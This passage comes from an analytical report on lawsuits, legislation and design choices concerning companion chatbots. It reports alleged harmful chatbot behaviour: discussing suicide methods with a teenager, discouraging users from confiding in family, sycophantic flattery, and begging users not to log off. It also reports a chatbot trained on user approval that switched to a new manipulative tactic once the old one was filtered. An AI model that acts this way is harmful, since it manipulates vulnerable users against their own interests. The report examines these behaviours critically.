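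The companies agreed to settle on 7 January 2026, before a jury could hear the evidence. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies had also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court papers disclosed no terms. A settlement is not an admission that the allegations were true. Because the case settled, no appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

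### The San Francisco cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. According to their complaint, the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from turning to his family, while OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. They call his death the predictable result of deliberate design choices.

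In its answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using the chatbot, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. It also blamed misuse, saying that he had bypassed the chatbot's safeguards in breach of the terms of use.

Both accounts could be largely accurate, since a chatbot might recommend a helpline a hundred times over several months and still give dangerous replies in between. The alleged flags matter more than the number of referrals because they bear on whether OpenAI had information about Adam in particular. A court might still have to decide whether a company "knows" something that its software has detected but no employee has read.

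Many similar suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a dozen earlier complaints in California by the campaign group Tech Justice Law and its partners. Many of these are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which puts related cases from different courts before one judge. The group and its partners filed four more complaints on 14 October and expect them to join the proceeding. Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same legal points repeatedly, but each claimant must still prove what caused their own injury.

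One of the October cases concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His father, Charbel, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. He said the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. The count suggests a preoccupation but doesn't show whether Mathias or the chatbot introduced it. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes another case, in which a man with bipolar disorder says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

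These are all allegations. When KQED reported on the cases on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### Florida and eight other states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits in their own courts. These eight states have the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints.

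The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, fed delusions, and helped with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also cite some OpenAI models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states say the harms were foreseeable.

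The states may find it easier to prove that the chatbot flatters users than that the company meant the flattery to hook them. Ordinary training can make a chatbot sycophantic even without an engagement target, so the states would probably need the company's training and release records to prove that intent.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards in August, and the Associated Press noted that all the incidents in the complaints might predate it. The states doubt that the teenage version is any safer, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in October that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended.

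These suits rest mostly on consumer protection law, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains. A state can win by showing that a company misled the public about a dangerous product. It doesn't necessarily have to prove that the company owed a particular user a duty of care, or that the chatbot caused a particular death. That makes the cases easier to bring, but the states could win all of them without any court deciding how carefully a company must design a chatbot. A company might respond by promising less about safety and leaving the product unchanged.

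### The verdicts and settlement against Meta

The states are following an approach that worked against Meta, although the three main outcomes of 2026 rest on different areas of law.

| Case | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligent design | Jury verdict of $6 million |
| New Mexico against Meta | Unfair practices, then public nuisance | $375 million from a jury and $567 million from a judge |
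| A coalition of states against Meta, federal court | Addictive design, concealment and children's data | Settlement of up to $18 billion |

The Los Angeles verdict is the most relevant to a duty of care. The claimant said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child, and the jury found that the platforms' negligent design had harmed her mental health. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the award. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that both companies had appealed by mid-July.

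A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta because it had told the public that its platforms were safe for children. In August a judge ruled that the company was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* (Moon, 2026) says this money will go to state programmes. Only the jury's penalties punished Meta for misleading consumers, though news reports often describe the combined $942 million as a consumer protection award. Public nuisance law deals with harm to a community, and the payment the judge ordered is meant to fund repairing that harm.

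In October, New Mexico won a much larger sum from Meta in a separate case, but that case was about deceiving Facebook users over privacy and has little bearing on addictive design (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026).

The states' federal case also concerned addictive design, but it ended without a verdict. In July a judge rejected most of Meta's attempt to end the case early, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. The trial began in August and lasted about a week before Meta settled. The Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) reports that Meta would pay the $18 billion over ten years, with about $5.3 billion of it depending on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying the same amount between them. The deal covers every state except New Mexico,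 which had already gone to trial by itself, and Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms too weak. The settlement needed a court's approval, and individuals and school districts can continue their own cases.

Meta also agreed to set a two-hour daily limit for children that only a parent can turn off, stop sending them push notifications during school hours, restrict "like" counts, and have an independent auditor check whether the measures work. Companion apps could easily copy most of these measures, since they also send notifications and can set time limits, but none would affect what a character writes when a child says goodbye.

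### What a social media verdict can settle for chatbots

The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can find that a company negligently made a product addictive and that this injured a particular person. This makes it harder for chatbot companies to dismiss such claims as fanciful. But the verdict binds only the parties to the case, and the jurors considered evidence about two social media platforms and one young woman.

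The appeal could matter more than the verdict because a published decision from a California appeal court on whether addictive design can count as negligence would bind trial judges throughout the state, including the one handling the San Francisco cases. A win for Meta and YouTube on that point could weaken the case of the families suing OpenAI, unless their lawyers can show that a chatbot is different from those companies' platforms.

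Chatbot cases differ from social media cases in ways that help both sides. Most of what people see on a social network comes from other users, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. Families also have chat logs, which can show exactly what the chatbot wrote in someone's last weeks. But relying on the chatbot's words makes it harder to separate a claim about design from a complaint about speech. A lawyer can challenge an endless feed without mentioning any post in it, but an objection to a chatbot begging a user not to leave depends on what the chatbot said.

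The settlement clarifies the law even less, because it gives the states money and product changes without any finding that Meta did anything wrong. It may still influence how chatbot companies behave, since they now know roughly what a coalition of almost every state can obtain.

### Speech and platform immunity

Free speech is probably the most serious defence. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, quotes Character Technologies' argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims blaming media companies for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. Judges worry that artists would avoid dark subjects altogether if grieving families could sue over a song or film.

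In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argued that Judge Conway was plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech, whoever the speaker is. He also called the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because no one can describe a defect without describing what the app says or does, and because design choices are themselves expression. An Illinois court had accepted a similar argument about the game platform Roblox, finding that "addictive" seemed to be just another way to say that its interactive features were engaging.

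His objection is strong for farewell messages that beg the user to stay, but weaker for other features. A court could order an app to stop sending notifications at midnight without changing what a character says. Age checks fall in between. Goldman argued that an app can't be defective for lacking them, because the First Amendment prevented the government from requiring them. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them for sexually explicit websites, which weakened his argument.

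It is harder for a company to defend a harmful reply as its own expression if nobody there chose it, but if the company did choose it, that choice is evidence of fault. Character Technologies avoided some of this difficulty by relying on its users' right to receive speech, but Goldman noted that this is an uncomfortable argument when the user was a boy allegedly addicted to what he received.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. It has been a major obstacle for people suing social networks, but it fits chatbots poorly because the company's model writes the replies. A company might invoke it where a user created the character, although Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data. The defendants in her case relied mainly on free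 speech.

### The user's own act

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide or crime, because they see it as a free act that breaks the chain of causation. But the act doesn't break the chain if the risk of that very act is what made the defendant's behaviour careless. For example, a hospital that leaves a suicidal patient alone with something dangerous can't escape liability by arguing that the patient chose to use it.

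How much this exception helps families depends on what they say the company did wrong. If they argue that it should have tested how its chatbot responds to suicidal users, suicide is the very risk they say it failed to address. Suicide is less directly connected to a complaint only that the company made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, which would make it hard for the company to call such conversations unforeseeable now, but it did so after Adam Raine's death.

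Manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, such as people standing on a chair. A chatbot company can foresee that teenagers will lie about their age and that some users will say a dangerous question is for a story. It has a better defence if someone went to unusual lengths to get around a safeguard that works for nearly everyone. In many states, misuse can reduce the damages even if it doesn't defeat the claim.

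OpenAI is also likely to argue that people were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. This defence is good if the same harm would have happened anyway, but poor if the chatbot made a fragile person worse, because a victim's existing vulnerability generally doesn't excuse the defendant. A jury can't determine from the general evidence on causation which of these happened in a particular case.

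### No knowledge of the individual

In the case over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no knowledge of the individual concerned. The people harmed were not using the chatbot, so the claimants can't rely on the company's relationship with its customer.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The court based that duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and no clinical relationship with any of them, and Judge Conway refused to infer a special relationship from control over an app.

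Not knowing about a particular user is therefore a good defence for OpenAI against a claim that it should have warned someone about them, but not against a claim about the chatbot's design. A carmaker can be liable for bad brakes without knowing who will drive the car. If a chatbot readily helps people to plan violence, a claimant could argue that the company should have found this in testing. They would still have to prove that the help made a difference, which is difficult if the attacker could have found the same information with a search engine.

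The defence also weakens as monitoring improves. Courts will have to be careful not to punish only the companies that monitor, because that would give them a reason to stop.

### Treating manipulation as a defect

Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, a legal scholar, has proposed that courts treat manipulative design as a product defect. Existing law addresses manipulation indirectly. Consumer protection suits focus on what a company told the public, while a design claim needs a dangerous feature, and a sentence such as "I get so lonely without you" doesn't look dangerous the way a faulty brake does. If manipulation itself could be the defect, Leah's parents could argue that the app was defective because it manipulated her feelings to keep her using it. It would matter less whether the sentence was harmless in isolation.

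The approach suits trained chatbots quite well because strict product liability doesn't require proof that anyone intended the defect. A company could therefore be liable for begging that emerged from training a chatbot on engagement. The obvious alternative design would be the same model trained with a different reward, or with manipulative replies filtered out.

Courts would need a workable definition of manipulation, however. Some people Shi and colleagues interviewed recognised flattery as manipulative but preferred it anyway, and it would be absurd to treat every charming reply as a defect. One fairly clear test would be whether the design works against a wish the user has just expressed. This would cover a chatbot that pleads with users to stay after they say goodbye, but not one that is merely warm, and probably not one that agrees with everything a user says.

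The proposal also leaves the two hardest problems unsolved. Goldman's objection about speech would still fully apply, since people manipulate each other mostly with words. A claimant would also still have to prove that the manipulation caused an injury. Leah's parents might easily convince a jury that the farewells were manipulative, but struggle to prove that they made her ill.

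## What do lawmakers and regulators require of chatbot design?

Most laws on companion chatbots require companies to tell people they are talking to a machine and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. In 2026, Washington, Oregon and California also restricted the techniques that keep people talking, but almost entirely for users under 18.

| Rule | Main subject | Applies from | Who enforces it |
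|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | National authorities |
| New York's companion law | Notices and crisis protocols | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | Notices and crisis protocols | 1 January 2026 | Injured users, in court |
| Australia's online safety code | Harmful content and age checks | 9 March 2026 | eSafety Commissioner |
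| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for defective products | 9 December 2026 | Injured people, in court |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Engagement techniques aimed at minors | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and injured users |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | Engagement techniques aimed at minors | 1 January 2027 | Injured users, in court |
| California's SB 1119 | Engagement techniques, time limits and audits | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |

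### Notices and crisis protocols

New York requires companies to notify users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that the chatbot isn't human (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) generally requires this notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. But if a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always give the notice and repeat it at least every three hours. Both states also require companies to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis line. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many of these referrals they made.

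The two laws may not cover the same products. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California exempts those "used only for" such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT and that New York's might not. The difference matters because several of the best-known cases of alleged harm involve ChatGPT.

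The newer laws are more detailed. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), Washington includes eating disorders in its crisis rules and requires reasonable measures to prevent replies that describe how to self-harm. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does if someone remains suicidal after a referral. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required since August 2026 that users be told they are talking to a machine.

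Fraser and colleagues think notices telling users that they are talking to a machine are worth having, even though most users already know, because the notices impose so little burden.

### Bans on engagement techniques

Under Oregon's law, if a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account, the company must take reasonable measures to prevent replies that express "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" or are meant to arouse guilt or sympathy. Such replies are similar to the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps. The company must also try to prevent "a system of variable rewards or affirmations" that reinforces behaviour or maximises engagement.

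The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* prohibits "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Gluck lists the law's eight examples, which include romantic role-play, prompting the user to return for emotional support, encouraging secrets from parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Because these are examples, a court could also apply the ban to techniques devised after 2026.

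California followed in September with SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. The Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill. Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, and *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a June draft, describes the bill as building on that proposal.

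The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent certain chatbot behaviour with children. This includes discouraging breaks, claiming to be capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

The three laws would treat some familiar techniques quite differently.

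| Behaviour towards a minor | Oregon | Washington | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't go, I get so lonely" | Banned | Banned | Banned as a claim to have emotions |
| "Before you go, one more thing" | Probably allowed | Unclear | Unclear; it may count as discouraging a break |
| Heavy flattery | Banned if part of a reward system | Banned if designed to foster attachment or prolong use | Banned if out of proportion |
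| A push notification from the character | Not specifically covered | Banned if it invites the user back for emotional support | Off by default |
| Three hours of chat in a day | Allowed, with a reminder to take a break | Allowed, with hourly notices | Blocked by default |

Oregon's clause on farewells covers appeals to guilt and sympathy. It would apply to several of the less effective tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, but probably not to "one more thing", the most effective reply.

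All three laws require reasonable measures, so a single bad reply doesn't necessarily violate them. A court would look at what the company did to prevent such replies, including whether it tested how the chatbot responds to goodbyes. This is close to captology's rule that designers are responsible for what proper testing would have revealed. SB 1119 is even closer, because it requires a company to assess child safety risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to reduce any it finds. It defines those risks as "reasonably foreseeable".

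The wording also determines how much a prosecutor has to prove about intent. Washington prohibits praise "designed to" foster attachment or prolong use, so a company could argue that nobody designed the praise to do that. The June draft of SB 1119 defined a sycophantic reply as one that validates the user "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". A prosecutor might have needed the company's training records or test results to apply that definition. Under the final version, a transcript may be enough, since a reader can judge from it whether the praise was out of proportion.

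None of the three laws clearly forbids training a chatbot on engagement, though Oregon's clause on reward systems comes closest. A company could still reward a chatbot for return visits, then try to filter out the prohibited replies. However, Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on user approval could switch to a different harmful tactic when they filtered its training data.

### California's limits and penalties

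SB 1119 also regulates the app around the conversation. By default, a child's account must have push notifications off, a limit of one hour per session and a limit of two hours a day across all of the company's chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings, so a teenager whose parent never links an account keeps them until 18. (The child can, of course, open another company's app after two hours.)

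Memory of past conversations is also off by default, with some leeway for users aged 16 and 17. The evidence for this rule is weak. Memory made little difference to most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though that trial tested adults.

The main trials of warm and flattering chatbots also tested adults. Lawmakers have applied the findings to children, which is a sensible precaution, but they require little more than a notice and a crisis line for adults.

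Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A company whose negligent violation of one rule affected 10,000 children could therefore owe $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious emotional distress.

These rules would help with only part of the case of Leah, the sixteen-year-old whose app begged her every night to stay. Her parents would no longer have to persuade a jury that designing an app to beg users to stay is careless. They would still have to prove that the app's pleas made her ill, though a prosecutor could seek a penalty without proving that.

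Under the enacted text on suicide and self-harm, a company that identifies a credible and imminent threat can either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Lecher slightly overstates this requirement in writing that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company must, however, try to notify a parent if it knows that conversations with the chatbot have led to a child's death or serious self-harm.

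Independent audits begin by January 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares start-ups a large expense, but it probably also covers most dedicated companion apps, including some of the worst performers in De Freitas and colleagues' audit.

SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed for users a company knows to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027, so the text seems to leave six months in which neither set of duties applies. The general crisis protocol continues throughout.

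### Age limits

A rule that protects only children depends on identifying them. Oregon's duties apply if a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. Washington's apply if the company knows that a user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors", a phrase the law doesn't define. Gluck considers Oregon's test broader because it probably requires companies to act on hints in the conversation.

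California lets companies either find out a user's age, mainly from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store, or give everyone the protections meant for children. The second option would extend the rules on begging and flattery to adults, but few companies are likely to choose it because it would also limit adults to two hours a day.

Other governments restrict access to chatbots. In 2026, New York enacted a ban on companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms, according to Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

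Australia's code, as Fraser and colleagues describe it, applies to services that could generate restricted material, such as pornography or encouragement to self-harm. Each company assesses its own risk. A company whose risk is high must check users' ages and control access. If the risk is medium, the company can choose between age checks and measures that make harmful replies less likely. The code also covers sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, which must hold their customers to Australian law. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can seek penalties of nearly A$50 million.

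Fraser and colleagues prefer this system to New York's and California's because the industry drafts the rules and a regulator approves and enforces them. (Raffaele Ciriello, one of the three, discloses an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner.) But they concede that the code contains few measures on unhealthy relationships. A chatbot that never mentioned sex or self-harm could beg an Australian teenager every night not to log off without obviously breaching the code.

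In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, companies could not design these services with the goal of replacing social interaction or inducing addiction. They would have to let people leave an emotional companion easily, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before offering such a companion to a minor. If someone explicitly threatened suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. The draft was open for comment until late January 2026, so the final wording may differ.

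### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's ban applies to adults as well as children, but it has a high threshold. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits an AI system if

1. it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. people therefore take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken; and
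4. the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A chatbot's message "I get so lonely without you" is deceptive and may keep someone talking who would have left. The ban probably wouldn't apply in most cases, because losing a few minutes is not a significant harm. A regulator would have a much stronger case if the company's own data showed users losing sleep for months.

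The word "purposefully" doesn't necessarily excuse a chatbot that learned to manipulate in training, because the second condition covers effects as well as aims. In guidelines from February 2025, which don't bind courts, the European Commission accepts that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities caused by age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm. Loneliness isn't listed, so a regulator would have to argue that it forms part of someone's social situation. Fines under either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

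The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm from products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it applies through each member state's national laws. It treats software as a product and allows claims for medically recognised damage to psychological health, settling two questions that American courts still argue about. Someone who developed diagnosed depression could therefore sue without proving that the company was careless. Becoming too fond of a chatbot would not be sufficient grounds for a claim.

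Under the directive, claimants must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A company remains liable for defects that arise after release while it still controls the product, as most chatbot companies do through updates.

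### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no comparable federal law on companion chatbots. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

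The FTC is right to ask these questions, because outsiders can read a chatbot's replies but not the company's training targets. The inquiry doesn't require anyone to change a product. The FTC used its power to gather information for studies. Its orders aren't accusations, though the agency can use what it learns in later enforcement. A similar study of social media and video streaming began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024. If this one takes as long, chatbots may have changed a great deal by the time it ends.

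### An open-ended duty of care

One draft of SB 1119 required a company to ensure that its chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor" (mark-up in CalMatters, 2026). Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The remaining duties are specific, so a company could satisfy each of them and its chatbot could still harm a child in some new way without breaking the rules on chatbot behaviour, although the company's risk assessment might have to cover the danger.

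Fraser and colleagues argue that the law lacks a general duty for companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. They sort existing rules into "locks and blocks" (age checks and content filters), measures aimed at unhealthy relationships, and ways of holding companies to account. They want all three, but think that even together these would leave the underlying problem unaddressed, which is the power a company gains by controlling a relationship someone depends on. The company earns money from the attachment, while users, families and public services bear most of the burden if it goes wrong.

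The way chatbots learn is another argument for a general duty. If lawmakers ban a list of techniques, companies can remove those replies, but training on engagement will favour whichever effective replies remain. If "I get so lonely" is illegal and "one more thing" is not, the chatbot may use the second more often. Lawmakers would have to keep extending the list, whereas a general duty would cover the replacement as soon as its harm was foreseeable.

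The proposal combines a duty of reasonable care with a duty to act in the user's best interests, and an app could meet the first without meeting the second. Suppose a lonely man happily pays $20 a month for a companion app but would be better off joining a choir. The duty of care would probably forbid the app to talk him out of joining. The duty to act in his best interests might require it to suggest a choir, and perhaps to tell him to cancel his subscription. This second duty resembles what a lawyer owes a client, and would be much harder for a business that depends on subscriptions to meet. A 2025 North Carolina bill proposed a similar "duty of loyalty".

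### Vagueness, over-restriction and speech

One objection to a broad duty of care is that companies want to know in advance what they could be liable for. Fraser and colleagues expect this objection and cite Britain as a warning. The British government first aimed for a broad duty of care for online platforms, but Parliament passed fairly specific rules that protect companies that follow them. Fraser and colleagues answer that courts already limit broad duties with ideas such as reasonableness, and that regulators and companies could write guidance together, as long as following it was not a complete defence. They leave the details for later work, so the objection still has some force.

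Specific rules can also be vague. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) complained that an earlier draft of SB 1119 imposed duties towards "users" without making clear whether adults counted. The coalition also called defining harm one of the most important and difficult tasks. The enacted definition is clearer and covers severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". However, a company assessing its risks might consider only how an ordinary child would react, and the children in the lawsuits were often already in trouble.

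Strict rules may also lead companies to shut children out. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms (California State Assembly, 2025). Almost any chatbot can produce a harmful reply if someone tries hard enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it might amount to a ban on minors using such tools at all. SB 1119 largely avoids this problem by requiring reasonable measures.

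Losing access to chatbots would deprive some lonely teenagers of comfort and many others of help with their homework. Gluck notes that the definitions in California and Washington may cover tutors and assistants whose main purpose isn't companionship. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, says that such bills "seek to regulate loneliness". That warning is fair for rules on how affectionate a chatbot may be, but it applies less to a rule that a chatbot must accept a user's goodbye, because people could still talk to it as much as they want.

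The American laws will probably face challenges under the First Amendment too. Gluck thinks Oregon's restrictions on simulated dependence and romance may raise the issue, since they govern what a chatbot tells people. California's limits on notifications and hours should be easier to defend because they apply regardless of what the chatbot says. If a court struck down the rules on flattery or romance, clauses in the California and Washington laws would keep the rest of each law in force.

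### Keeping sales out of companionship

In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Mauricio Figueroa (2026), a legal scholar at Durham University, proposes a clear legal separation between commercial and non-commercial conversations, and a ban on undisclosed promotion within affectionate ones. If a user told a companion chatbot that she felt ugly after a break-up, and it recommended a face cream because the manufacturer had paid, she would take the suggestion as a friend's advice. The loss to any one person may be trivial, but Figueroa argues that across millions of conversations the practice would be very profitable and would corrupt the affectionate conversations it depends on.

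California has adopted a weaker version of Figueroa's separation for children. Under SB 1119, a company must label advertisements and can't target them using personal information about the child from the chat, but it can use an interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. So a companion chatbot could still show a labelled advertisement for trainers to a boy who has just said he wants some. Figueroa's version would presumably keep the advertisement out of that conversation, or at least require the chatbot to step clearly out of its role first.

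His proposal has a practical advantage in the United States, where courts give commercial speech less protection than other speech and give misleading advertising none. A ban on hidden promotion should therefore survive a legal challenge more easily than a ban on simulated romance. The ban would need careful wording, because people also ask companions where to eat or what to buy. SB 1119 exempts recommendations that a user explicitly requests, but users would still want to know if a restaurant had paid to be mentioned.

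Separating advertising from affection would do little about subscription companion apps that carry no advertisements. Their characters can still plead with users not to leave because the company wants next month's payment. Washington and California partly address this by banning requests for gifts or purchases presented as necessary to maintain the relationship, but again only for minors. Figueroa cites a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend, and neither state's ban would have protected him.

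## What can a developer do differently, and does it work?

A developer can make a chatbot less manipulative at every stage, from choosing its optimisation target to monitoring it after release. Experiments show fairly clearly that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become to it. Much less evidence supports the features that companies publicise, such as break reminders.

### A better target

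Time spent and return visits are easy to measure, but neither shows whether people are glad they used the product. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to that of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. A product that serves only the immediate wish would give the smoker the cigarette. A companion app does much the same if it keeps chatting at one in the morning with someone who has said they need more sleep.

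Their paper proposes causes of harm for others to test, and treats each as a point where a developer could intervene. Besides engagement targets, the causes include training on data full of needy characters and designing companions to seem as if they have real feelings.

Suppose an app asks new users what they want from it, and a man answers that he wants to see more people. The company could ask him every month how often he has met friends, and count the app as a success only if he meets them more often. This would take months, while an A/B test on return visits takes days. It would also rely on users' own reports, and the man might cancel his subscription once he was seeing more people.

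OpenAI has partly moved away from using engagement to measure success. In August 2025 it wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left ChatGPT having done what they came for. But it said it also looked at whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. You can't tell from return visits alone whether a product is useful or compulsive, and the sycophantic "HH" model reportedly won its A/B tests because of them.

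No published trial has tested a chatbot built around users' long-term welfare. The nearest evidence is Kirk and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a developer could reduce users' attachment by making a chatbot somewhat less warm, without making it less useful. This wouldn't necessarily make users happier, though, since their emotional health was the same with the warm and cold versions.

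### A better training signal

A company could also change which replies it rewards. It could ask users the next day, "Are you glad you had that conversation?" instead of recording whether they wrote again within ten minutes. Few people would answer, but Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, which were also rare. Each answer would cover a whole conversation, so it would be harder to tell which replies to reward. Some users would also be glad of a conversation that had only flattered them.

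Developers can also subtract points for replies that a second model flags as manipulative. Suppose a chatbot begs users to stay in 20% of its replies to goodbyes, and begging earns 1 point for keeping people talking. With the formula and the β of 0.5 used earlier for flattery, training raises begging to 65%. A penalty of 1 point cancels the reward and leaves begging at 20%, while a penalty of 2 points cuts it to about 3%. This works only for tactics that the second model detects, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned a new tactic when they filtered out the old one.

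A company can also choose which conversations to learn from. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. One tester played a teenager who hadn't slept for four days and was hearing voices. During the conversation, ChatGPT asked which of two replies the user preferred, to help evaluate a new version. A person in that state is a poor judge of which reply is better. OpenAI already has software that detects signs of psychosis, so it could exclude such conversations with little extra work.

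### Written rules

Several developers publish rules for how their models should behave. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the models not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's genuine interest. The constitution allows reliance that the user would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it.

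OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 that organises the rules around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The value of minimising harm is close to captology's rule about predictable outcomes, except that OpenAI asks the model to do the predicting. A chatbot's plea not to log off would be hard to reconcile with human agency.

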